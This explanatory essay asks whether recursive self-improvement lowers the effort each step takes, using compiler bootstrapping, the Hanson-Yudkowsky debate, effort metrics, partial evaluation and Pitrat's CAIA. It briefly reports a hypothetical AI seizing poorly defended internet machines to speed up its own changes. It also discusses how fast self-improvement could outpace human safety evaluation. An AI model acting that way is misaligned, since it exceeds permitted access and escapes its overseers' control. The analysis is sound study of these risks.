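# Recursive self-improvement by programs that build their own capabilities: does each step take less effort?

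## The question and how effort is counted

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system helps produce a better successor, which in turn helps produce the next. The idea suits computer programs especially well because a program is text that other programs can write and revise. A program that solves problems can therefore work on improving itself, and if it succeeds, the new version may be better at improving itself too. Whether the effort per step falls, stays level or rises is an open question. It could rise if the easy improvements come first and better tools don't make up for the difficulty of those that remain.

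Programmers have used a mild form of this for decades. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. A compiler also has to be compiled, usually by an earlier compiler. Programmers call this bootstrapping, which means using the present version of a tool to build the next. *Bootstrapping the compiler*, a guide from the maintainers of the programming language Rust, describes how a script downloads a recent release of the compiler and uses it to compile the new one. Rust's developers wrote the first compiler in another language, OCaml, but they abandoned that version long ago, so building a modern Rust compiler now requires a slightly older one.

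Suppose the new compiler's source code contains a better method of producing fast programs. The old compiler translates that source correctly, but with the old methods, so the resulting compiler makes fast programs but is itself slow. An older edition of Rust's guide, *Bootstrapping the Compiler*, explains that the Rust developers therefore run the new compiler on its own source to optimise it. This second pass produces a fast compiler that makes fast programs. A third pass over the same source would add nothing, so any further gain requires someone to write a better compiler.

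A solver is a procedure that handles a whole class of problems. Compilers, search methods, theorem provers and coding models (language models that write programs) are all solvers. Most solvers contribute nothing to their own construction. For example, a chess program can beat every human player and still be no help in writing the next one. Self-improvement needs a higher-order capability, an ability to produce or improve other abilities, such as writing a program that writes programs. A system with such a capability reaches a new level of automation when it takes over another part of the work of building itself.

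In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude language models, illustrates such levels with a history of its own work. Its staff wrote their code by hand until 2023, when they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents, which are language models with access to files and tools, wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents were also running the code and passing hours of work to other agents. At the level that nobody has reached, the models would build and train their own successors.

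### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists have dreamed of software that can improve itself since the field began, according to Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early hint of the idea in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951), where he reviewed a work on calculating machines by D. R. Hartree. Hartree had kept an open mind on whether machines would one day think for themselves. Good thought this depended on finding a suitable programme, and added that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". He was describing a threshold, and did not discuss a machine that gets better at programming by programming itself. He dropped the subject in the next sentence because he felt it didn't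 suit such a matter-of-fact book.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) introduced the loop fourteen years later. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this passage first in a chronological collection of about thirty works that define the idea or a closely related one.

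Good establishes that such a machine could design a better one, but he gives no reason to think each new design would take less work than the last, so "unquestionably" is a strong word here. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to the same sentence, arguing that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the rest of the process.

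The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later than the argument it describes. Cunningham and colleagues call its origin unclear, but credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and perhaps coining it, in work from 2001 onwards. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, listed it among the advantages that artificial minds might have over evolved ones. He reasoned that once an AI has any intelligence, however primitive, it can use that intelligence to build more. He later developed this idea into a case for sudden and very fast progress.

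Writers have since used the phrase for two different things. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, such as a hammer used to forge a better hammer. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this includes almost every technology there has ever been. Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no system can yet do so. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by Cunningham, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI laboratories compounds.

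People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are therefore often talking about different things. In the wide sense it began with compilers at the latest, and in the narrow sense it has not begun. Neither sense determines how much effort a step takes, since a fully automated step can take far more than one in which people do half the work. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase for this sort of reason and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up even though outside inputs such as people and chips stay fixed. The wide sense is more useful for counting effort because it covers existing systems, in which people still do part of the work.

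### Human work, machine work and elapsed time

"Effort" can mean three different quantities. Human work is the time people spend on a step, conveniently measured in person-days. Machine work is the computation the step uses, measured in processor-hours or money. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of the step to its end. Ten people working for one day do the same amount of human work as one person working for ten days, but the elapsed time differs by a factor of ten.

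A single step can take less of one kind of effort and more of another. For example, the second pass of building the Rust compiler requires no more work from the programmer, who has already written the source, but the computer has to build the compiler again. The current Rust developers' guide warns that this takes a very long time. For everyday development, it usually advises stopping after the first pass, since programmers mind the wait more than the machine work.

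*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a larger case from AI research, in which a team of Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The researchers scored each method from 0 (no improvement on the weak supervisor) to 1 (as good as a strong model trained on the correct answers). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. The agents ran for a total of 800 hours and cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour.

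People had spent about fourteen person-days searching for a method, while the agents needed very little human help with their search. Elapsed time fell much less, from seven days to five, and the machine work added a substantial cost. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage because it leaves out the human work of setting up the problem. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into data sets that would be hard to cheat on, and the agents did better when each began from a different research direction. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

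Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents running in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. This would reduce the elapsed time but not the amount of computation.

A count of human effort should include the hours spent checking code as well as the hours spent writing it. Anthropic reports that writing code and running experiments now take "almost nothing in human time", though they still use computation. But somebody has to read what the agents produce, and the company has found that human review of code has become a new bottleneck, a task that limits the whole process however fast the rest becomes. Anyone who counts only the hours spent writing code will wrongly conclude that human work has nearly vanished.

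### A worked example

Effort falls from one level to the next only if each level's tools multiply productivity by more than the difficulty grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first level of automation takes 100 person-days and that each level is 3 times as hard as the one before for somebody who starts from scratch. Without new tools, the second level would take 300 person-days and the third 900. If each finished level leaves behind tools that make a worker 4 times as productive, the second level takes 300 ÷ 4 = 75 person-days. The third takes 900 ÷ 16, or about 56, because two sets of tools make the worker 16 times as productive. If each level's tools only double productivity, the three levels take 100, 150 and 225 person-days.

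| Level | From scratch | Each level's tools give ×4 | Each level's tools give ×2 | A single ×4 gain, never repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| 3 | 900 | 56 | 225 | 225 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 42 | 338 | 675 |

Whether each level takes less effort than the last depends on the ratio of *d*, the factor by which difficulty grows from one level to the next, to *p*, the factor by which each level's tools multiply productivity. Level *n* takes 100 × (*d*/*p*)^(*n*−1) person-days. The effort per level falls when *p* is larger than *d*, stays at 100 person-days when they are equal, and rises when *p* is smaller. By the tenth level, the falling series is down to about 8 person-days and the rising one is above 3,800. In the falling series, the total human work never exceeds 400 person-days, however many levels are completed.

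Showing that a tool helps is therefore not enough to show that each step takes less work than the last. Every level's tools help in both the third and fourth columns, yet in the fourth the work still grows by half at each step. A falling series is a case of recursive gain, in which each successor makes a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed.

The last column shows what happens when a tool helps a great deal, but only once. The second level takes less effort than the first, just as in the falling series, so anyone who stopped measuring there could not tell the two apart. From the third level on, each level takes three times as much work as the one before. A system that improves its ability to make improvements can also need more effort for each step. In the series with doubling productivity, every level makes the builders better at building, but each step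 still takes more effort than the last. The wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong distinguishes such systems from ones that only improve themselves, and its claim that each of their steps yields exponentially more than the last is therefore too hasty.

Whether a project is getting easier can depend on whether effort is counted as human work, machine work or elapsed time. Suppose five people share the work in the falling series, so that the first three levels take 20, 15 and about 11 days to build. Each level ends with a 30-day training run that cannot be shortened, and each run uses three times as many processors as the one before. Human work then falls by a quarter at each level, while machine work triples. Elapsed time per level falls from 50 days to 45 and then to about 41, but it can never drop below 30.

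In real projects, *d* and *p* can change from one level to the next, so a falling series can turn upward at any level. If the fourth level in the example were 5 times as hard as the third, instead of 3 times, it would take about 70 person-days, compared with 56 for the third. Tools from different levels may also overlap, so that their gains do not multiply. Both factors have to be measured separately for each kind of work.

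The speed of successive levels matters for catastrophic risk because people need time to test a new system and to decide on rules for its use. In the imagined project, a 45-day safety evaluation ends just as the second level is ready, but the third level exists before the evaluators have finished with the second. As human work falls, fewer people may also be looking closely at each step. In the extreme case that Clark describes in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports his fears that present methods of making models behave as intended may break once the systems are much smarter than their supervisors, and that small errors will build up over generations. A method that is 99.9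 per cent reliable in each generation is only about 95 per cent reliable over fifty. Better tools might speed up testing too, though Anthropic expects its faster scenarios to leave far less room for preparation. If effort rises from level to level, each system will take longer to build than the last, leaving more time for testing, unless its builders add people or machines.

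## The argument that each level makes the next one cheaper

The worked example took the power of each level's tools as given. People who expect effort to fall have an argument for why the tools should outpace the difficulty, and it has four premises:

1. Building the next level of automation is itself a problem.
2. The program's general solvers apply to that problem.
3. The new level, once it works, improves those solvers.
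4. The improvement outweighs the added difficulty of the level that follows.

If all four premises hold at every level, each level takes less effort than the one before. The first three show only that the tools help. All three held in the series where each level's tools doubled productivity, but the work still grew by half at every step. Premise 4, the disputed one, amounts to saying that *p* is larger than *d*.

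The earlier premises can fail too. Premise 2 fails for a chess program that can't help write its successor. It is more likely to hold for a coding model, which can write programs but may still be unable to design something better than itself. Yampolskiy considers the fundamental open problem of the field to be whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable, and therefore more complex, system.

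### Flatline or explosion

Yudkowsky argued for premise 4 in late 2008, in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts are collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" is slang for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. One post, "Recursive Self-Improvement", describes progress on Earth as a stack of processes. Natural selection built human brains, and brains worked out methods such as science and the division of labour. Those methods produced knowledge, which people used to make goods and machines. Nobody used the machines to redesign the brain, so the products at the bottom of the stack did not change the processes at the top.

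He argued that constant natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, and that constant brains had then made technology grow exponentially or a little faster. An AI that rewrites its own code would use its abilities to improve the intelligence that produces them. His next post, "Hard Takeoff", compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount each year, so the total grows linearly, whereas using it to buy more bonds makes the total grow exponentially.

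Yudkowsky expected a self-improving program to "either flatline or blow up", and his examples of flatlining were real programs. An optimising compiler that rewrites itself gets only one boost in speed. EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. Yampolskiy describes a similar outcome for a code-optimising program applied to its own code. It might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second and, a few passes later, nothing. The writer Ted Chiang has likewise compared AI to compilers, which can improve themselves only up to a point.

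So premise 4 is false for weak systems by Yudkowsky's own account, because programmers have to keep working on the program until its improvements are large enough to lead to others. His prediction requires that this threshold be above the level of the programs of 2008. The failure of those programs doesn't show where the threshold is or rule out that it exists.

Yudkowsky also thought that steady, human-scale progress would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", which he compared to a very narrow keyhole. The way small changes compound gives this idea some support. If each level takes 5 per cent less work than the last, the work per level falls to about 8 per cent of its original amount after fifty levels. If each level takes 5 per cent more, it grows more than elevenfold.

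The keyhole looks wider in the equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes it as

rate of progress = *k* × *A*^*b*,

where *A* is the system's capability, *k* is a constant and *b* expresses how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. (The usual letter for the exponent is *r*.) Counting each doubling of capability as one step, the equation makes every step take 2^(1−*b*) times as long as the last.

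| *b* | Shape of growth | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 2 times as long |
| ½ | Quadratic | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | Exponential | The same |
| 1½ | Reaches a vertical asymptote | 0.71 times as long |

Each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before only when *b* is above 1. In the last row, all the doublings together take less than three and a half times as long as the first, so capability would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing intervened. When *b* is between 0 and 1, capability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Yudkowsky would answer that history rules out values in this range, because human brains have produced exponential growth without changing themselves. That answer assumes the growth came from better ideas, but much of it may have come from the rising number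 of people and machines at work.

Each step can take less effort than the last without producing a vertical asymptote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces the power of *A* with *A* log *A*. Starting from a capability of 2, successive doublings then take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. The total time still grows without limit as the doublings continue, so capability stays finite at every date. A fixed delay in the loop also prevents an asymptote. In the invented project with a 30-day training run, no amount of extra capability per run could produce one, because the time per round would have to shrink towards zero.

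A reader of *hard takeoff* pointed out that Yudkowsky gives up on predicting the trajectory quantitatively, because each turn of the loop would amplify small jumps and bottlenecks, yet still calls the middle path unlikely, which is a judgement about the trajectory. The reader has a point. A process that amplifies small differences is hard to keep on a middle path, but without knowing the size of those differences one can't say how soon it will leave that path, or in which direction.

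More computers might help a stalled program start improving again. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it had already planned, and that takes over poorly defended machines on the internet to finish sooner. This would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation, since he assumed that the AI's efficiency stayed the same, at least for the moment. Yampolskiy does not count such cases as recursive improvement, because buying more memory of the same type leaves a system no better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would count.

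The philosopher David Chalmers framed the argument as a mathematical induction. In Yampolskiy's summary, an AI produces a slightly more capable AI, which does the same, and after enough generations one is superintelligent. The induction relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an AI's ability to design later AIs rises in proportion to its intelligence.

This thesis is about how capable a successor an AI can design, not how much work the design takes. Suppose that each AI designs a successor a fifth more capable than itself, but that the first design takes one month and each later design takes twice as long as the one before. Ten generations multiply capability by about six, as the thesis predicts, but they take 1,023 months, or 85 years. The induction holds even though premise 4 fails at every generation. Yampolskiy's own definition includes something closer to premise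 4. He requires a recursively self-improving system to get "better at getting better", with improvements that become more substantial over time. In 2015 he knew of no working software that met the definition.

### Tools, science and diminishing returns

Hanson based his objection in the debate on how tools in general improve. People use one type of tool to improve another, and these improvements can lead back to the first. If the circle is short and each tool greatly improves the next, a whole set of tools may improve very quickly. Hanson argued that these "storms" of mutual improvement usually end soon, and he thought no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy. He then imagined a company called UberTool that would keep its improvements to itself, use them to build better tools, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries.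 He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's closest real example was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team saw the potential of computers long before most people did. It worked for years on tools for making better tools, but these did not seem to make it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

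If he is right, a typical new tool improves only a small part of the job, so *p* is small. For example, a tool that makes a tenth of the work ten times as fast still leaves 91 per cent of the total effort. That gives a *p* of about 1.1, so a level takes more work than the last if it is more than about 10 per cent harder.

Hanson also expected gains to spread among many producers. Competitors in farming and industry had learned from one another through leaks and shared standards, which kept the leaders from pulling far ahead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with a chain of inventions from mechanical gears to the steam engine and the railway, each a starting point for other people's work. But spreading the gains doesn't make a step take more work, and a laboratory that copies its rivals' methods may even need less work to build its next system. The objection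 counts against the claim that one program will leave everybody else behind, which is different from premise 4.

Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not, since Engelbart's mouse did nothing to improve the brains that would design the next device. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and didn't see why AIs would build on past successes any better than human teams with tools do. The example of Engelbart's laboratory can't settle the disagreement, because it is one case, its members did nearly all the thinking themselves, and the money ran out. But it does show that a team can be very skilled at using its tools to improve those tools and still see no dramatic fall in effort.

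In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet extended the objection to science, which he regarded as an existing self-improving system. He argued that such systems don't progress exponentially in practice because bottlenecks and diminishing returns absorb the added effort. Yudkowsky had answered this kind of comparison in 2008, arguing that science has always relied on brains of the same design, whereas an AI could change the design of its own mind. He compared extrapolating from science to such an AI with extrapolating from a bird's flight in air to flight outside the atmosphere. His argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on the history of science, but it is not evidence that effort will fall once the design of minds starts to change, and Chollet's bottlenecks could persist even with better minds at work.

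Diminishing returns could also undermine Chalmers's thesis, since an AI's design ability might rise more slowly than its intelligence. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that returns often diminish as people put more cumulative effort into optimising a system. Yampolskiy expects ordinary self-improving software to make the easiest improvements first, then find fewer and smaller ones.

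This pattern can be hard to see when costs are falling. In many industries the cost of a product falls by a fixed proportion each time cumulative production doubles, a regularity called the experience curve. If the proportion is a fifth, each halving of the cost takes slightly more than three doublings, or an almost ninefold increase in cumulative production. If production grows exponentially, costs still fall at a steady yearly rate, so a chart of cost against time doesn't show that each halving took far more production than the last.

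Yudkowsky's evidence against steeply diminishing returns came partly from anatomy. A human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. He reasoned that if intelligence rose only with the logarithm of processing power, such a modest increase could not have brought our ancestors to human intelligence. He conceded that biological analogies are always risky. A further difficulty is that brain size reflects the resources needed to run a better brain, whereas premise 4 concerns the effort needed to design one, which took natural selection millions of years.

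In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that the two sides state their assumptions more precisely by writing down return-on-investment curves and specifying which curves past observations had already ruled out. Such a curve would show how much further improvement a given investment of thought yields. MIRI, which published the report, lists the evolution of hominids, Moore's law and the record of chess programs among the possible evidence in its announcement, *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013). In the report's abstract, Yudkowsky acknowledged that these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" had so far received little attention. Under his proposal, evidence could count against premise 4, provided that people agree on what counts as a step that takes less effort.

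### An exact test

*From Grind to Grasp*, by the Google DeepMind researcher Sunehag (2026), has since offered an exact criterion for recursive gain. It compares a system, the producer, with the successor it helped to make, and it has two conditions. First, the producer must have contributed causally to its successor. An evaluator can check this by replacing a part of the producer and seeing whether the production of the successor changes. A part that the producer merely copied unchanged into the successor doesn't count. A new version that engineers built without help from the old one fails this condition, however good it is.

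The second condition is that the successor must need strictly less work than its producer for a comparable further improvement:

*w*(successor, *q*) < *w*(producer, *q*).

Here *q* is the level of improvement and *w* is the least work a system needs to achieve it. A successor can also pass by making a larger improvement than its producer could with the same resources. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if every successor in the chain shows such a gain over its own producer. The evaluator, the method of counting work and the boundary of the system must stay the same throughout.

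The limit on outside information must also stay the same, because hints can make a program seem more skilled than it is. Suppose a program has to find a secret string of 20 zeros and ones by testing candidates. In the worst case, it tests all 1,048,576 of them. Each digit revealed in advance halves the number of candidates, so with ten digits revealed the program needs at most 1,024 tests, even though it is no better at searching.

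A successor does not pass the test merely by needing less work to reach a fixed score, because it starts closer to that score. Suppose a system that scores 70 would need 100 hours to produce one that scores 80. Its successor scores 78 and would need 30 hours to produce one that scores 80. That is 70 per cent less work, but the successor has to gain only 2 points instead of 10, so it needs 15 hours per point, compared with 10 for its producer. Sunehag therefore measures each improvement against the system that made it. A fairer comparison would be between the hours the producer needs to go from 70 to 80 and the hours the successor needs to go from 78 to 88.

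Gaining ten points may be harder near the top of a scale than in the middle. Sunehag's criterion makes premise 4 precise, but which improvements count as equal depends on the fixed evaluator, so a system could meet the criterion under one evaluator and fail it under another.

A language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so the criterion compares the work that each system needs for the same probability of success. Adding up the budgets of separate stages can give the wrong total. Sunehag gives the example of two independent stages, each of which takes one unit of work nine times out of ten and eleven units otherwise. One unit is enough for 90 per cent reliability on either stage alone, but completing both with 90 per cent reliability requires a budget of twelve.

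Human work can fall while machine work rises, as in the project with the 30-day training runs, so a system can pass if judged by human work and fail if judged by machine work. Each run in that project used three times as many processors as the last, which kept it to 30 days. If the number of processors stays fixed, elapsed time can start to rise. Suppose the human part of three successive improvements takes 5, 2.5 and 1.25 days, while the machine part takes about 0.4, 1.25 and 3.75 days. Sunehag shows that elapsed time can't be shorter than the longer of the two parts, so the three improvements take at least 5, 2.5 and 3.75 days.

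### A search that gets cheaper

The number of steps needed to make an improvement of a fixed size cannot keep falling forever. A computer works in whole steps, so each reduction saves at least one step, and any successful run needs at least one. A process that starts at *w* steps can have at most *w* − 1 reductions. If the first improvement takes five steps, the later ones can take four, three, two and one, and then the reductions must end. To go further, the systems must make larger improvements or receive more information. This limit is far off for a process that starts at a trillion steps, but a steady percentage fall would reach it in fewer reductions. A process that started at 1,000 steps and needed a quarter fewer each time would fall below one step after 25 reductions.

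Sunehag uses a small search program to show that several rounds in a row can pass. The program has an unordered catalogue of all sixteen four-digit strings of zeros and ones, and must first find 0000. It divides the catalogue by first digit into two groups of eight, then divides the group that starts with 0 by second digit, and continues until 0000 is alone, keeping the groups it sets aside. When it is next asked for 1000, it can start from the saved group of eight strings that begin with 1 instead of going through the whole catalogue again.

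| Round | String to find | Size of the starting group | Catalogue digits read | Instructions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 16 | 30 | 735 |
| 2 | 1000 | 8 | 14 | 598 |
| 3 | 1100 | 4 | 6 | 525 |
| 4 | 1110 | 2 | 2 | 484 |

Every round brings the same size of improvement, with two more strings becoming quick to find, which Sunehag defines as taking no more than 37 instructions. Each round also takes less work than the one before. The total work falls more slowly than the reading because 459 instructions recur in every round, mostly to write out the states of the producer and the successor. To confirm the cause of the saving, Sunehag undoes the first division made in a round. The next round then takes as much work as the round before it, so the whole saving comes from the index that the program has just built.

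The first three rounds show recursive gain. The fourth has no successor to make a further improvement, because the requests have run out. Sunehag also chose the requests so that each search would begin in a group left over from the previous one. The requests do not get harder, since a search for any of the four strings would read the same 30 digits if it started from the undivided catalogue. Difficulty therefore stays level (*d* = 1), and any useful index is enough to reduce the work. The example proves that a chain of recursive gains is possible, but it provides little evidence about premise 4 when each level is harder than the last.

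### When savings grow but steps do not get cheaper

Sunehag contrasts recursive gain with cumulative deepening. In cumulative deepening, each achievement is harder than the last to reach from the original starting point, but the products of earlier work make it easier than it would otherwise be. His example is a program that reads a row of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even (the row's parity). After each report, the row grows by one digit and the program has to report again.

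The program needs *n* + 1 steps to process a row of *n* digits from the beginning, one for each digit and one to give the answer. If it has kept the previous answer and its place in the row, it needs only 2 steps, one to read the new digit and one to give the updated answer. At 100 digits, the saved state cuts the work from 101 steps to 2. Over the first hundred tasks, the program uses 200 steps in total if it keeps its state and 5,150 if it starts afresh each time.

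Each new digit adds one step to the work from scratch and one step to the saving, so the millionth digit takes 2 steps, the same as the second. The next task takes less work only when the saving grows by more than the work from scratch does. Whether a stored product is worth keeping is a separate calculation, which has to include its upkeep.

Reductions in effort can also build up across a whole research community. Shared methods and software libraries may make every advance take less work than it would have without them, even as comparable advances take more and more work. Wen and colleagues therefore cannot establish recursive gain by measuring a reduction in effort on one task. A test would have to let the agents they compared help build successors, and then measure how much work those successors need for a comparable further improvement.

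## Compilers, partial evaluators and CAIA

A compiler written in the language it translates must itself be translated, but no compiler exists yet for a new language. *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA* (Porcheron, 2022) describes the usual solution. The programmer first writes a compiler in machine language for a small part of the new language, with one kind of loop, say, instead of two. The programmer then uses that part to write a second compiler, which handles a larger part of the language. The first compiler translates the second, and the programmer can then write a third using the larger part. After a few rounds, the compiler covers the whole language and can translate its own source.

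Each round makes the next more convenient, since the programmer has a richer language to work in. Jacques Pitrat, a French AI researcher who spent much of his career on bootstrapping, recommended the method for any job that people feel would be easier if they had already done it. But a person still has to write each of these compilers, and the computer only translates them.

### Why recompiling stops helping

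When programmers bootstrap a compiler as Rust's developers do, a third pass over the same source adds nothing. Call the old compiler A and the source code of the better one S, and suppose that the better compiler produces programs that run four times as fast. A translates S into B1, which is slow. B1 translates S into B2, which is fast, and B2 translates S into B3, which is identical to B2.

B3 must match B2 bit for bit, unless something other than the source, such as the date, affects the output. B1 and B2 are both correct translations of S, so they follow the same procedure and give the same output for any input, although B2 gives it sooner. B1 produces B2 by compiling S, and B2 produces B3 by compiling the same source. GCC, a widely used C compiler, can build itself in three stages like these and then compare the last two results, where a difference is a sign of a bug.

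If B1 takes 20 minutes to translate S and B2 takes 5, every later copy will also take 5. A thousand more passes would take 5,000 minutes of machine time and change nothing, because S already contained the whole improvement. A faster compiler helps programmers improve S only by shortening the wait between experiments.

### Specialising a program to known inputs

Partial evaluation automates more of the programmer's work. A partial evaluator, or specialiser, takes a program and some of its inputs and produces a new program that needs only the remaining inputs. The partial evaluator does in advance the work that depends only on the known inputs.

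A program can raise a number *x* to the power *n* by starting from 1 and multiplying *n* times by *x*. When *n* is 5, the program multiplies five times, subtracts 1 from a counter five times and checks six times whether it has finished, which makes 16 operations. If *n* is always 5, a specialiser can do the counting once and produce a program that does just the five multiplications by *x*, which saves 11 operations per run. If the specialiser needs 1,100 operations to produce the new program, the savings equal that effort after 100 runs.

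The idea becomes more powerful when the program is an interpreter, which runs other programs without compiling them. An interpreter takes two inputs, a source program and that program's data. It reads each instruction, works out what it means and carries it out, and it has to work out the same meanings again on every run. In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura pointed out that a specialiser could work out the meanings in advance for a given source program. The resulting program only carries out the instructions, so it is a compiled version of the source.

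A specialiser also has two inputs, the program to specialise and the known input, so it can work on itself. Write spec(*p*, *s*) for the program that it produces from a program *p* and a known input *s*. Given the remaining input *d*, the new program must do what the old one would have done with both:

spec(*p*, *s*)(*d*) = *p*(*s*, *d*).

The three Futamura projections follow from this equation.

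| Projection | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| First | spec(interpreter, source) = compiled program | Specialising an interpreter to one source program compiles that program |
| Second | spec(spec, interpreter) = compiler | Specialising the specialiser to an interpreter gives a compiler |
| Third | spec(spec, spec) = compiler generator | Specialising the specialiser to itself gives a program that turns interpreters into compilers |

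The second projection produces a compiler without anyone having to write one. By the equation, spec(spec, interpreter)(source) equals spec(interpreter, source), which is the compiled program from the first projection, so spec(spec, interpreter) takes in source programs and returns compiled ones. The third projection works the same way, because spec(spec, spec)(interpreter) equals spec(spec, interpreter), which is a compiler. Someone who designs a new language then only has to write an interpreter for it, which is usually much easier than writing a compiler.

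So one program yields three levels of automation, and the second and third need hardly any extra human work once the specialiser is good enough. If the compiler generator is then given the specialiser itself as input, it produces another copy of itself, because spec(spec, spec)(spec) equals spec(spec, spec). As with B3, this round adds nothing new to what went into the last one.

Researchers did not get a specialiser to work on itself until the mid-1980s. In 1985 Neil Jones, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard of the University of Copenhagen reported on one called Mix, which handled programs in a small language resembling Lisp. Mix produced working compilers for small languages and a compiler generator. Earlier attempts at self-application had tended to produce huge, slow programs, because the specialiser had to allow for every combination of known and unknown inputs. Mix avoided this with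 a preliminary pass that marked which parts of a program depended only on the known inputs. In the first version, people had to mark by hand which function calls to expand. A later version did this automatically, using a method the researchers had worked out.

Specialisation of this kind usually makes a program faster by a roughly constant factor, because it removes unnecessary steps but keeps the method. For example, bubble sort orders a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items, and may need 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000. Merge sort, a different method, needs fewer than 10,000. If a specialiser made each comparison in the bubble sort ten times as fast, the sort would still take as long as about 50,000 ordinary comparisons. Replacing the method saves more time, but a specialiser like Mix does not do that.

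### CAIA, an artificial AI researcher

Pitrat wanted a program that would also take over the search for better methods. He called his system CAIA, from the French for "artificial researcher in artificial intelligence". Sabah (2022) explains his reasons in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*. Pitrat thought AI was probably the hardest problem people had ever taken on, and that they might not be intelligent enough to solve it without help from AI itself. A program can change its own modules, whereas people can't change the structure of their brains. He also complained that AI researchers were too intelligent and not lazy enough, so they did work they should have left to their systems.

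Pitrat's method relied on declarative knowledge, which states what is true without specifying how to use it. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti (2024) quote an example he gave in 1982, the statement A = ADD(B, C). A program can use it to calculate any one of the three values from the other two, or to detect a contradiction if it has all three. A conventional programmer would have to write a separate procedure for each of the three calculations and another for the check.

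The computer can't run such a statement until something has turned it into a procedure. Pitrat wrote the rules for doing this as declarative statements too, and called them metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge. The rules can therefore translate themselves, just as a compiler can translate its own source. An earlier system, MACISTE, already worked this way. It compiled all its own knowledge and metaknowledge, but Pitrat had to start it off by supplying the metaknowledge in an increasingly declarative form (Pitrat, 1996, *Implementation of a reflective system*).

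Porcheron tried self-application on a smaller scale as Pitrat's doctoral student. One of his example rules is that if *y* is a friend of *x*, and *z* is a friend of *y* and over 20, then *z* is a friend of *x*. A meta-rule has the same form but is about other rules. One meta-rule detects when a rule's conclusion can satisfy a condition of another rule, and it would warn that the friendship rule can trigger itself and might run forever. He wrote 500 meta-rules, 400 of which analysed and compiled other rules. The rules of a prototype expert system ran much faster once his meta-rules had compiled them than they did under a conventional inference engine, the usual program for applying rules. When he showed Pitrat this result, Pitrat said it was very good, but that he now had to apply the meta-rules to themselves.

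Porcheron did so with about forty of them. They ran much faster than under the conventional engine, and slightly faster than the starting version, which had used a hand-chosen order for the rules and their conditions. The system could now work out a good order itself, so the rules were easier to write. This saved human work, but the saving came from one round of self-application. As with the compilers, compiling the same rules again would bring no further gain unless somebody first improved the meta-rules.

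### A general solver at work

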